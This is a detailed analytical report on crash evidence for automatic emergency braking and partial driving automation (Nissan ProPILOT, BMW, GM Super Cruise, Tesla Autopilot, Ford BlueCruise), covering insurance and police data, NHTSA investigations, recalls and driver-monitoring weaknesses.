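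The same increase would inflate PARTS's main result, because the study uses crashes in which a car is hit from behind as its controls. The true reduction in crashes in which a car hits the one ahead would be 39%, not 49%.

A more innocent explanation is that people who bought AEB as an option drove more. If they drove 20% more, other drivers would hit them 20% more often per insured vehicle year even if AEB never braked. In that case the PARTS method would be sound, and Cicchino's study would understate the benefit, since the reduction per mile would be 58% rather than 50%.

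Two of Cicchino's other results also suggest that sudden braking is not the whole cause. Cars with only a warning were hit from behind 13% less often than cars without one, perhaps because warned drivers brake sooner and more gently. The early Volvos, which had automatic braking but no warning, were hit 12% less often. But they braked automatically only at low speeds, when a following driver can stop in a shorter distance, so they are not a full test of the effect of sudden braking.

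The best evidence is the PARTS mileage study described earlier, which found no sign that cars with AEB were hit from behind more often per mile. Even a 3% increase, the upper limit in its cautious analysis, would make the offset share only about 0.1. The study covered no models from before 2018, so early AEB may have caused some of the increase Cicchino found. A large offset of this kind looks unlikely for recent vehicles.

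HLDI's Mazda study provides little evidence on whether automatic braking leads to more cars being hit from behind. When someone drives into the back of a Mazda, the other driver's insurer normally pays for the damage, so the crash doesn't appear among the Mazda's liability claims. It may appear in claims for injuries to people inside the Mazda, which some policies cover regardless of fault. HLDI found no significant increase in those claims with any bundle of features.

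Any relocation of this kind should also shrink as AEB spreads, because the car behind is increasingly likely to have AEB too, which may stop it in time.

### Braking for nothing

False braking is a new kind of failure that AEB introduces. Because crashes are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce far more false stops than useful ones. The General Motors cars without a warning or AEB ran into another vehicle about once every 170 insured vehicle years. A system that prevents 43% of those crashes prevents one about every 390 vehicle years. If it also braked without cause once a year in each car, it would make about 390 false stops for each crash it prevented. It would still do more good than harm if fewer than one in 390 of those stops caused a crash of similar severity.

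NHTSA opened investigations of Honda and Tesla in February 2022. The Honda investigation covered about 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs, after 278 complaints that the cars' AEB had braked with nothing in the way. Six alleged a collision with minor injuries. In April 2024, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage and widened it to nearly 3 million vehicles.

NHTSA's Tesla investigation, which it closed in July 2026, covered about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The agency had received 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking at highway speeds. Drivers reported that it happened while driver assistance features such as adaptive cruise control were on. Much of the problem therefore seems to involve continuous automation rather than AEB.

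These complaints show that the failure happens but not how often. Many drivers never complain, and some may mistake a correct intervention for a false one. A defect investigation is meant to determine whether a fault requires a recall, so it doesn't have to produce a crash rate.

False braking should mostly cause crashes in which the braking car is hit from behind. The PARTS mileage study counted these crashes whatever the reason for the stop and found no increase, so false braking probably does not cancel much of AEB's benefit on average. But one maker's bad system could go unnoticed in that average, because PARTS groups vehicles from several makers so that nobody can identify individual companies' results. Tesla is not a member of PARTS.

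### The carmakers' commitment and the federal rule

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit AEB to at least 95% of their new US vehicles. They had until 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and until 2026 for those up to 10,000. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that they had met the second target too.

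The commitment required only modest performance. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to reduce the car's speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. It did not have to prevent the collision or detect pedestrians. Many current systems do much better, and since 2024 IIHS has tested them at higher speeds, with targets that include a motorcycle and a semitrailer.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) would set a far stricter standard. Cars would have to avoid hitting other vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, and the system would have to be able to activate at speeds up to 90 mph. As amended in November 2024, the rule gives most carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review it. *The Road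 Ahead for FMVSS 127*, from the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case is on hold while the government prepares changes.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". These shortcomings are compatible with the improvement PARTS measured, because most crashes in police data are less demanding than the rule's hardest tests.

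NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. A car that must avoid a collision at 62 mph has to start braking while the obstacle is still far away and harder to identify, so a stricter standard could cause more false stops unless the sensors improve. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension "an unnecessary delay" that puts road users at risk (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

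The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the proposed delay. Nearly all new cars will have AEB either way, but the delay would give carmakers two more years to legally sell systems that fail to stop for a pedestrian at night.

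## Adaptive cruise control with lane centring in Nissan and BMW cars

Partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, does far more of the driving than AEB. But the Nissans and BMWs that offered it also had AEB, so it could make them safer only by preventing crashes that the emergency features would not have prevented.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, gives reasons to expect that partial automation could prevent crashes that emergency features don't. Adaptive cruise control keeps a longer gap, so fewer emergencies should develop. In simulators and road trials, drivers who used it tailgated less and braked hard less often. Automatic emergency braking works less well at high speeds and with motorcycles and trucks. Lane departure prevention, which briefly steers a drifting car back into its lane, may act too late if a tree or barrier is close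 to the road. But partial automation relies on similar sensors, so it may fail in the same situations.

Nissan added ProPILOT Assist to the Rogue, a small SUV, in model year 2018. A radar tracks the car ahead and a camera finds the lane markings. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) lists the conditions for steering assistance: visible lane markings, the driver's hands on the wheel, and no steady rain that needs the wipers. Below 37 mph, the system also needs a vehicle to follow. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car gives a series of warnings, brakes briefly, and then slows to a stop with its hazard lights flashing.

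### What the insurance claims showed

In HLDI's 2019 results, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 43% fewer for injuries to other people, after accounting for cruise control and the emergency features. HLDI called this early evidence that the system was preventing crashes, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Cars with ProPILOT Assist accounted for only about 9,000 of the 462,000 insured vehicle years in the study.

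The benefit disappeared when HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 with 2019 models included. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with AEB and a collision warning had 8% fewer property damage liability claims, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further.

HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers BMW and Mini cars over 8 million insured vehicle years. It compares cars that have each package with cars that have none.

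| Package | Liability claims for property damage (95% interval) | Liability claims for injuries | Collision claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with collision and lane departure warnings | −13% (−16% to −10%) | −19% | −7% |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | −25% (−35% to −13%) | −26% | −7% |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control and lane centring | −25% (−29% to −21%) | −31% | −9% |

Adaptive cruise control seems to double the reduction in property damage claims, but better automatic emergency braking (AEB) could account for the whole difference. Cicchino found that BMW's AEB combined radar with a camera only on cars that also had adaptive cruise control. On some models, AEB worked at all speeds on cars with adaptive cruise control, but only up to 35 mph on cars without it.

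The comparison between the last two packages avoids this problem and shows no benefit from lane centring, but it is imprecise because few cars had adaptive cruise control without lane centring. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent suggests that lane centring could have raised or lowered property damage claims by about 15%.

Claims also don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so a real benefit on motorways could go undetected among thousands of claims for bumps in car parks. Matt Moore of HLDI, commenting on an earlier version of the BMW study, suggested that lane centring added nothing because BMW meant it only for freeways, which are relatively safe, and because it works only when the driver switches it on (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2020).

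### Crashes per mile on motorways

Cicchino looked for that hidden benefit in police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. The study covers Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and most of the BMW and Mini models in HLDI's analysis. It counts only the crashes that partial automation ought to prevent, in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead or leaves its lane unintentionally. It separates motorways (interstates, freeways and other limited-access roads) from slower roads.

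HLDI supplied mileage estimates based on odometer readings. Cicchino then used negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts that allows for more variation than chance alone would produce. The model has this form:

expected crashes = miles × base rate × driver factor × state factor × model-year factor × equipment factor

The equipment factor is the rate ratio. A ratio of 0.74 means that cars with the equipment have 26% fewer crashes per mile than similar cars without it, for drivers of the same age group and sex in the same state.

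| Cars with partial automation, compared with | Crash type | Rate ratio on motorways (95% interval) | Rate ratio where the limit is 35 mph or less (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissans with AEB alone | Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissans with lane departure prevention alone | Lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMWs with lane departure prevention alone | Lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

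The Nissan figures for motorways seem to show the benefit that HLDI could not detect. Rogues with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had a ratio of 0.90 for rear-end crashes, so each added feature seems to lower the ratio further.

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on slow roads, a bigger difference than on motorways. Drivers seldom use partial automation on residential streets, and the Nissan's lane centring works there only behind another vehicle. If the system caused the lower crash rate, the difference should be large on motorways and close to zero on slow roads. Something else about those cars or their owners must explain most of the slow-road difference, and it probably lowered the motorway rate as well.

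If that unknown advantage were equally strong everywhere, dividing 0.74 by 0.57 would remove it, giving 1.30, or 30% more motorway rear-end crashes than expected from the slow-road record. This is not good evidence of harm, because a rough 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.0. But it shows how much the apparent benefit depends on comparing the right cars.

The check could hide a real benefit because Cicchino's mileage figures cover all roads together. People who buy ProPILOT Assist may do more of their driving on motorways, which would make their motorway crash rate look too high and their slow-road rate too low. But the difference would have to be large to explain the whole pattern. If other Rogue owners drove 30% of their miles on motorways, ProPILOT owners would have to drive about 60% of theirs there to have 43% fewer slow-road crashes for this reason alone. A smaller difference, combined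 with ProPILOT owners being more careful, is more plausible.

Cicchino counted only crashes that the system was supposed to prevent, so the study could not detect harm that moved to other types of crash, such as being hit from behind. Without an established reduction, we also cannot meaningfully calculate what share was offset by harm elsewhere.

### Headlights and lane departures

Lane departures on the Rogue follow much the same pattern. Cars with ProPILOT Assist had 25% fewer on motorways and 31% fewer on slow roads. On motorways, the difference was also larger in the dark, which here includes dawn and dusk. Before adjustment, the rate was 41% lower in the dark and 12% lower in daylight.

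This points to headlights. Rogues from those years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. IIHS had already found that headlights it rates acceptable reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with those it rates poor.

Headlights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A 15% improvement is much smaller than the difference at night, and headlights should matter less for rear-end crashes, since the car in front has tail lights. Lane centring could also have contributed to the night-time pattern, since it might help tired drivers most. The lower crash rate on slow roads is stronger evidence against crediting the system, because lane centring was hardly ever working there.

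BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer motorway lane departures than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not estimate the effect on BMW rear-end crashes because the differences in AEB would have distorted the estimate.

Both sets of results are based on small numbers. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were in 73 relevant rear-end crashes and 69 lane departures on motorways, and BMWs with partial automation were in 72 lane departures.

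### Road departures in the PARTS data

PARTS studied far more crashes, and neither Nissan nor BMW supplied data to its January 2025 study, so its results are a separate test. It compared cars that had different lane features with cars that had none, counting crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars with lane departure prevention, which PARTS calls lane keeping assistance, had 5% fewer of these crashes (95% interval 3% to 8%). Cars that also had lane centring had 4% fewer (1% to 8%). Adding continuous steering to brief corrections at the edge of the lane therefore had no measurable benefit.

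The lane features also did not become measurably more effective between model years 2015 to 2019 and 2020 to 2023, though AEB did. Cars with lane centring showed the smallest benefit on roads with speed limits above 65 mph, where drivers should have the most use for it. PARTS found the results by speed limit unintuitive, and they may partly reflect differences between posted limits and actual driving speeds.

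Applied to the raw counts, the formula described earlier suggests a much larger benefit. The control crashes are again hits from behind.

| Lane features | Road departures | Control crashes | Ratio | Reduction from raw counts | Reduction after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133,761 | 586,899 | 0.228 | – | – |
| Warning only | 20,530 | 98,405 | 0.209 | 8% | 2% (not significant) |
| Warning and departure prevention | 31,408 | 202,283 | 0.155 | 32% | 5% |
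| The same, with lane centring | 17,819 | 131,119 | 0.136 | 40% | 4% |

For lane centring, the calculation is 1 − (17,819 ÷ 131,119) ÷ (133,761 ÷ 586,899), or about 40%. PARTS then made the same kinds of adjustment as for AEB, including one for model year, which matters because cars with lane centring tend to be newer. After these adjustments, the estimate falls to 4%.

A carmaker that published the raw 40% would badly mislead readers, even though the calculation is correct. The adjusted figure is much better, but it is sensitive to errors in the adjustment. For AEB, adjustment reduced the estimate from 58% to 49%, so even a fairly large mistake in the adjustment would leave a substantial benefit. For lane centring, adjustment removed about nine-tenths of the raw difference, measured on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses. Removing another tenth of the raw difference would eliminate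 the benefit, while removing a tenth less would double it. The published interval does not account for this kind of error.

As with AEB, the estimate could also be inaccurate if the automation changes how often cars are hit from behind. The PARTS mileage study's estimates for steering features were too imprecise to resolve this.

### Why the benefit could never be large

Even excellent partial automation would have few crashes to prevent on interstates. Interstates accounted for 26% of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but only 10% of police-reported crashes. IIHS estimates that rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6% of all police-reported crashes.

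This 6% is the maximum for a perfect system that every driver used for every interstate mile. If drivers used it for half of those miles, the maximum would fall to 3%. If it then prevented half of the relevant crashes, total crashes would fall by 1.5%, and some of that reduction would duplicate what AEB already achieves. HLDI's interval for property damage claims on BMWs with lane centring is about 8 percentage points wide, so an effect of that size would be too small to detect.

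Drivers often use partial automation for well under half of their driving. In a trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version, but individuals ranged from 0.2% to 65%. People also tend to switch partial automation off on sharper bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road. It can prevent fewer crashes if drivers use it mainly when driving is easy.

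However, the ceiling rises as carmakers extend these systems to ordinary roads, where most crashes happen. The software also has to handle more situations there, including junctions, cyclists and oncoming traffic. The 6% counts every crash equally, so it does not show how many deaths a perfect system could prevent.

### Super Cruise and other newer systems

The BMWs and Nissans in these studies were from model years 2013 to 2019 and had early systems. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", but IIHS accepts that newer versions may be safer. Some systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, including Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and a current version of ProPILOT Assist, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

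GM introduced Super Cruise on a Cadillac saloon in model year 2018. It works only on roads that GM has mapped, and it uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had the same emergency features but no Super Cruise. The researchers came from GM, which paid for the study, and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI). They found no detectable difference in crash risk, but only 18 of their 276 relevant or control crashes involved a car with Super Cruise.

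One of their tests used records of whether the system was on, which police reports and insurance claims lack. GM identified eight relevant crashes of cars with Super Cruise on compatible roads, and the system had been on around the time of one of them. Owners used Super Cruise for about 18% of their miles on such roads, so if it made no difference to crash risk, one or two of the eight crashes should have happened with it on. There would still have been a 20% chance of none happening with it on, so the test could not have shown a benefit however safe Super Cruise was.

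The same study found weak evidence of harm. Cadillac saloons with Super Cruise had somewhat more sideswipes than expected, with a p-value of 0.12. That was the lowest p-value of six tests, and six independent tests would produce one at least that low about half the time even if the system had no effect.

*Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, again from UMTRI and GM, provides more favourable evidence. They collected data over ten months from 5,829 vehicles with the 2021 version of Super Cruise. At typical levels of traffic, hard braking was 37% less frequent with the system on than with it off, comparing the same vehicles on the same stretches of road at similar times. Drivers also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often. In 2.8 million miles with the system on, no vehicle sent an automatic crash alert.

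Fewer hard stops and lane changes should mean fewer chances to crash. Comparing each vehicle with itself removes the differences between owners that complicated the Nissan study, but not the differences between drives. Drivers were about twice as likely to use Super Cruise in free-flowing traffic as in half-congested traffic, and more likely to use it when it wasn't raining. Some of the smoother driving may therefore come from drivers choosing calmer moments to use Super Cruise, even on the same road at the same hour.

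The absence of crash alerts is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rogues with only emergency features had about 23 relevant motorway crashes per 100 million miles driven on all roads. If a quarter of those miles were on motorways, their rate was about 90 crashes per 100 million motorway miles. At that rate, two or three crashes would be expected in 2.8 million miles, some of them probably too minor to trigger an alert.

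Emergency features have kept improving, which leaves fewer crashes for partial automation to prevent. A May 2026 study by UMTRI and GM examined more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. According to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026), AEB on GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 reduced injury crashes by 57% and lane keep assist reduced them by 14%. The 14% reduction is well above the 5% in the PARTS data, but it covers only injury crashes and a single manufacturer.

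Customers have now driven enough miles with Super Cruise for a proper test. GM (2026) announced in April that they had driven a billion hands-free miles in nearly 750,000 vehicles. At the Rogue's crash rate, that distance would include about 900 relevant crashes. That would be enough to detect even a modest reduction if researchers could compare them with manual driving on the same roads in similar traffic. GM is better placed than insurers or the police to make that comparison because its connected cars record when Super Cruise is on.

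## Tesla Autopilot and driver inattention

Like GM's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot relies on the driver to watch for its mistakes. It combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, Tesla's name for lane centring. NHTSA investigated it for more than two and a half years because Teslas using it kept running into stationary emergency vehicles that their drivers had time to see.

### Why people watch badly

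The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about pilots and the people who run industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate, which usually include taking over when the machine fails. Taking over requires skill, and people lose skill at jobs they no longer do. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened. More reliable automation may therefore make its operators worse at stepping in.

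In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) apply this to semi-autonomous cars, whose drivers must stay attentive to technology they cannot fully control. The law holds the driver responsible but requires little training for this task.

Drivers who do notice a problem may respond too slowly. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) note in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that people who switch from driving to monitoring have too little to do, which makes them less vigilant and slower to react. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over, during which a car doing 70 mph covers about 85 metres. Many of those experiments warned the driver, but a Level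 2 system may not detect its own mistake, leaving the driver to spot the danger unaided.

Drivers in laboratory studies know someone is watching them, so studies of ordinary driving are more informative. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 drivers for four weeks. Half drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and half drove a Volvo that also had lane centring. After a month, drivers using the Volvo's lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample was small, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road.

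An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), was more reassuring. It covered more than 100,000 miles of Autopilot driving. Tricky situations led drivers to take over about once every 9 miles, and the researchers concluded that drivers stayed alert enough to cope. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because having to take over every ten minutes or so keeps reminding drivers to watch the road, and a better system would give them fewer reminders.

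### Failures multiplied by misses

A simple formula shows how automation can improve without crashes falling:

crash rate = system failures per mile × chance that the driver misses one

A failure here means a mistake that would cause a crash unless the driver stepped in. Suppose an early system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of failures, resulting in one crash every 100,000 miles. If a later system fails once every 10,000 miles but its driver has relaxed and misses 10% of failures, the crash rate is the same.

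The table shows other possibilities, all with invented numbers. The offset share is the number of extra crashes that happen because drivers pay less attention, divided by the number the better system would have prevented if their attention had stayed the same.

| System and driver | Failures | Misses | Crashes per million miles | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1% | 10 | – |
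| Better system, equally attentive driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Better system, less attentive driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 5% | 5 | 44% |
| Better system, much less attentive driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 10% | 10 | 100% |
| Better system, very inattentive driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 20% | 20 | 211% |

A tenfold rise in misses is an assumption, but not an absurd one. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month with the system on would go from one failure a month to one every ten months, which is a long time to stay ready for the next one.

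Inattention can also cancel only part of the gain from a more reliable system. A driver can't miss more than 100% of failures, so the crash rate can't exceed the failure rate. Once a system fails less than once every 100,000 miles, it is safer than the early system in the table even if the driver is asleep. The danger is therefore greatest in the middle, when a system works well enough that people stop watching it but still requires supervision.

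The formula requires the chance that a driver misses an actual failure, which can differ a lot from the share of time drivers spend looking away. Suppose failures average 1 in 10,000 miles. Half the miles are on quiet roads, where drivers would miss 19% of failures, and half are on busy roads, where they would miss 1%. There would be about one crash every 357,000 miles if nine in ten failures happened on busy roads, but one every 58,000 miles if nine in ten happened on quiet roads. Drivers who look up when the road looks difficult are fairly safe from failures in places that look difficult. They are at greater risk when the system fails somewhere that looks easy, such as a clear stretch of motorway with a fire engine stopped on it.

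Nobody outside the carmakers has the data to fill in the formula. The formula requires a count of all failures, including those the driver caught. Drivers often take over out of caution, so engineers would have to replay each takeover in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed. They would also need gaze recordings from before each failure, mileage with the system on for each type of road, and crash rates for the same drivers on the same roads with the system off.

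Even the crash count is incomplete. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), part of the Autopilot investigation, found that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive device. Tesla's published rates count these same crashes. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Antenna damage or a lack of mobile coverage can also prevent Tesla from receiving data on severe crashes.

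### Crashes into emergency vehicles

NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 August 2021, after eleven reported collisions since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By June 2022 it had removed one collision from the list and added six, some of them involving road-maintenance trucks. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes these 16 crashes, all on motorways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

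In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the driver was gripping the wheel enough for the car to register it, but nobody took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers seem to have been complying with Tesla's attention check, but it tested for hands on the wheel, which is a poor guide to where someone is looking.

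The other safety features didn't make up for this. The forward collision warning activated in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact, too late for a driver who needed two or three seconds to take over.

NHTSA then moved the case to a more detailed stage and looked for similar crashes elsewhere. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 were of three types.

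| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left it | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been in view. It had been visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and for less than 2 seconds in only 8. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in 5 seconds. A driver may see a stopped vehicle before realising that it isn't moving, so the time available to react was somewhat shorter than the time the hazard was visible, but it should still have been enough in most cases.

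NHTSA also had data on how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and the figure for steering was 78%. Some of the people hurt were outside the car. In March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

The accidental switch-offs are a new kind of failure, because in an ordinary car the driver always knows who is steering. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer shut off, but the cruise control kept the car moving. If the driver didn't notice, the car would drift out of its lane with nobody steering. In NHTSA's closer analysis of 55 such crashes, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override.

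NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining "a weak driver engagement system" with permissive automation. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off when the driver corrected it, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from participating in the driving.

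This is strong evidence that inattentive drivers crashed while using Autopilot, but much weaker evidence of how often they did. When a driver notices a failure and brakes in time, there is usually no crash for NHTSA to review. So in crashes of this kind, most drivers will have reacted late, whether drivers in general miss 1% of failures or half of them. People also look at their phones in cars without automation, so some of the 211 frontal crashes might have happened anyway.

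### The recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The company didn't concede that the steering or braking was defective.

The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. According to the Tesla news site Teslarati, it also added checks for drivers using Autosteer away from motorways or approaching traffic lights and other traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that 2,007,492 cars, or 99%, had been remedied by the end of 2025. Few recalls that require a garage visit could match that rate, but it only shows how many cars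 have the update.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for doubt. The agency had identified 20 crashes of the three types in cars with the update, and its preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why these weren't part of the recall.

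None of the 20 crashes had a recorded injury. NHTSA's count for the year to August 2023 included 216 crashes of the three types, but comparing the two totals can't show whether the update reduced crashes. The 20 crashes cover only a few months, during which cars were receiving the update at different times, and NHTSA had no mileage for either period. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or published a finding on whether the remedy is adequate.

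### Alerts and driver-monitoring cameras

A torque sensor in the steering column is a cheap way to check on a driver, since it only has to detect a slight pull on the wheel. But a driver can easily supply that pull without looking at the road. Mukherjee and colleagues describe 103 interviews with Tesla users, many of whom had misunderstood the hands-on-wheel check or found it easy to get around. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others didn't know the system's limits. Interviews can show why people misuse a system, but not how common the misuse is.

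IIHS researchers observed the same kind of learning directly in a 2024 study. Fourteen people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Together they covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated beyond the first stage fell by almost two-thirds.

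The drivers had clearly learned to respond to the warnings. It is less clear that they had learned to watch the road, because a quick tug on the wheel stops the warning whether or not the driver is looking. This kind of alert system trains people to tug the wheel. For the same reason, a carmaker that reports fewer escalated alerts hasn't shown that its drivers are more attentive.

IIHS has rated how well partial automation systems guard against misuse. To do well, a system has to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, issue rapidly escalating alerts, and lock out drivers who ignore them. It also must not work if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or turned off automatic emergency braking. In March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. Super Cruise was one of two rated marginal, a Lexus system was rated acceptable, and none was rated good. The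 ratings assess design, and researchers haven't yet shown that better-rated systems have fewer crashes, which would be hard to do with so few well-rated systems on the road.

How the steering responds to the driver may also matter. George and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator on a two-lane rural road and had them overtake slower traffic. In each automated run, the software failed without warning and steered toward a motorcyclist. In one design, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel together; in the other, the automation stopped steering once the driver applied enough force. Participants who steered harder against the automation felt that the car understood them less, and they disliked resistance to their own steering. This fits NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot. But the participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36 who had been told to expect failures, and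 George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show that cameras that track the driver's face can fail too, though they should be a better check than a torque sensor. In both crashes, the driver of a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving and has a camera to check where the driver is looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

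In San Antonio, at about 9:48 on a February night, the Ford was doing 75 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's screen, probably at the navigation. In Philadelphia eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Ford was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stationary vehicles and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. Just before each crash, the driver of a car ahead had swerved around the same obstacle.

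All three people who died were in other vehicles, while the two Ford drivers had minor injuries. If BlueCruise contributed to the deaths, it harmed people who hadn't chosen to use it.

The NTSB identified two weaknesses in Ford's monitoring. The camera couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the driver's view of the road, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. If, hypothetically, the alert sounded after 5 seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second would never hear it, despite watching the road only 10% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would cover about 150 metres during each look at the screen.

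Both weaknesses can be fixed. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and recognise objects such as phones in the driver's line of sight. It also wants automatic emergency braking, which Ford let drivers turn off, to be on whenever BlueCruise is. It wants tighter limits on speed too, since drivers could set the adaptive cruise control to go up to 20 mph over the speed limit, or use BlueCruise without the function that follows speed limits.

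AEB probably would not have prevented these crashes at the speeds involved. The NTSB judged that Ford's emergency features likely could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at motorway speed at night. The federal AEB standard that NHTSA has proposed to delay covers such situations. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver earlier or reduce the force of the impact.

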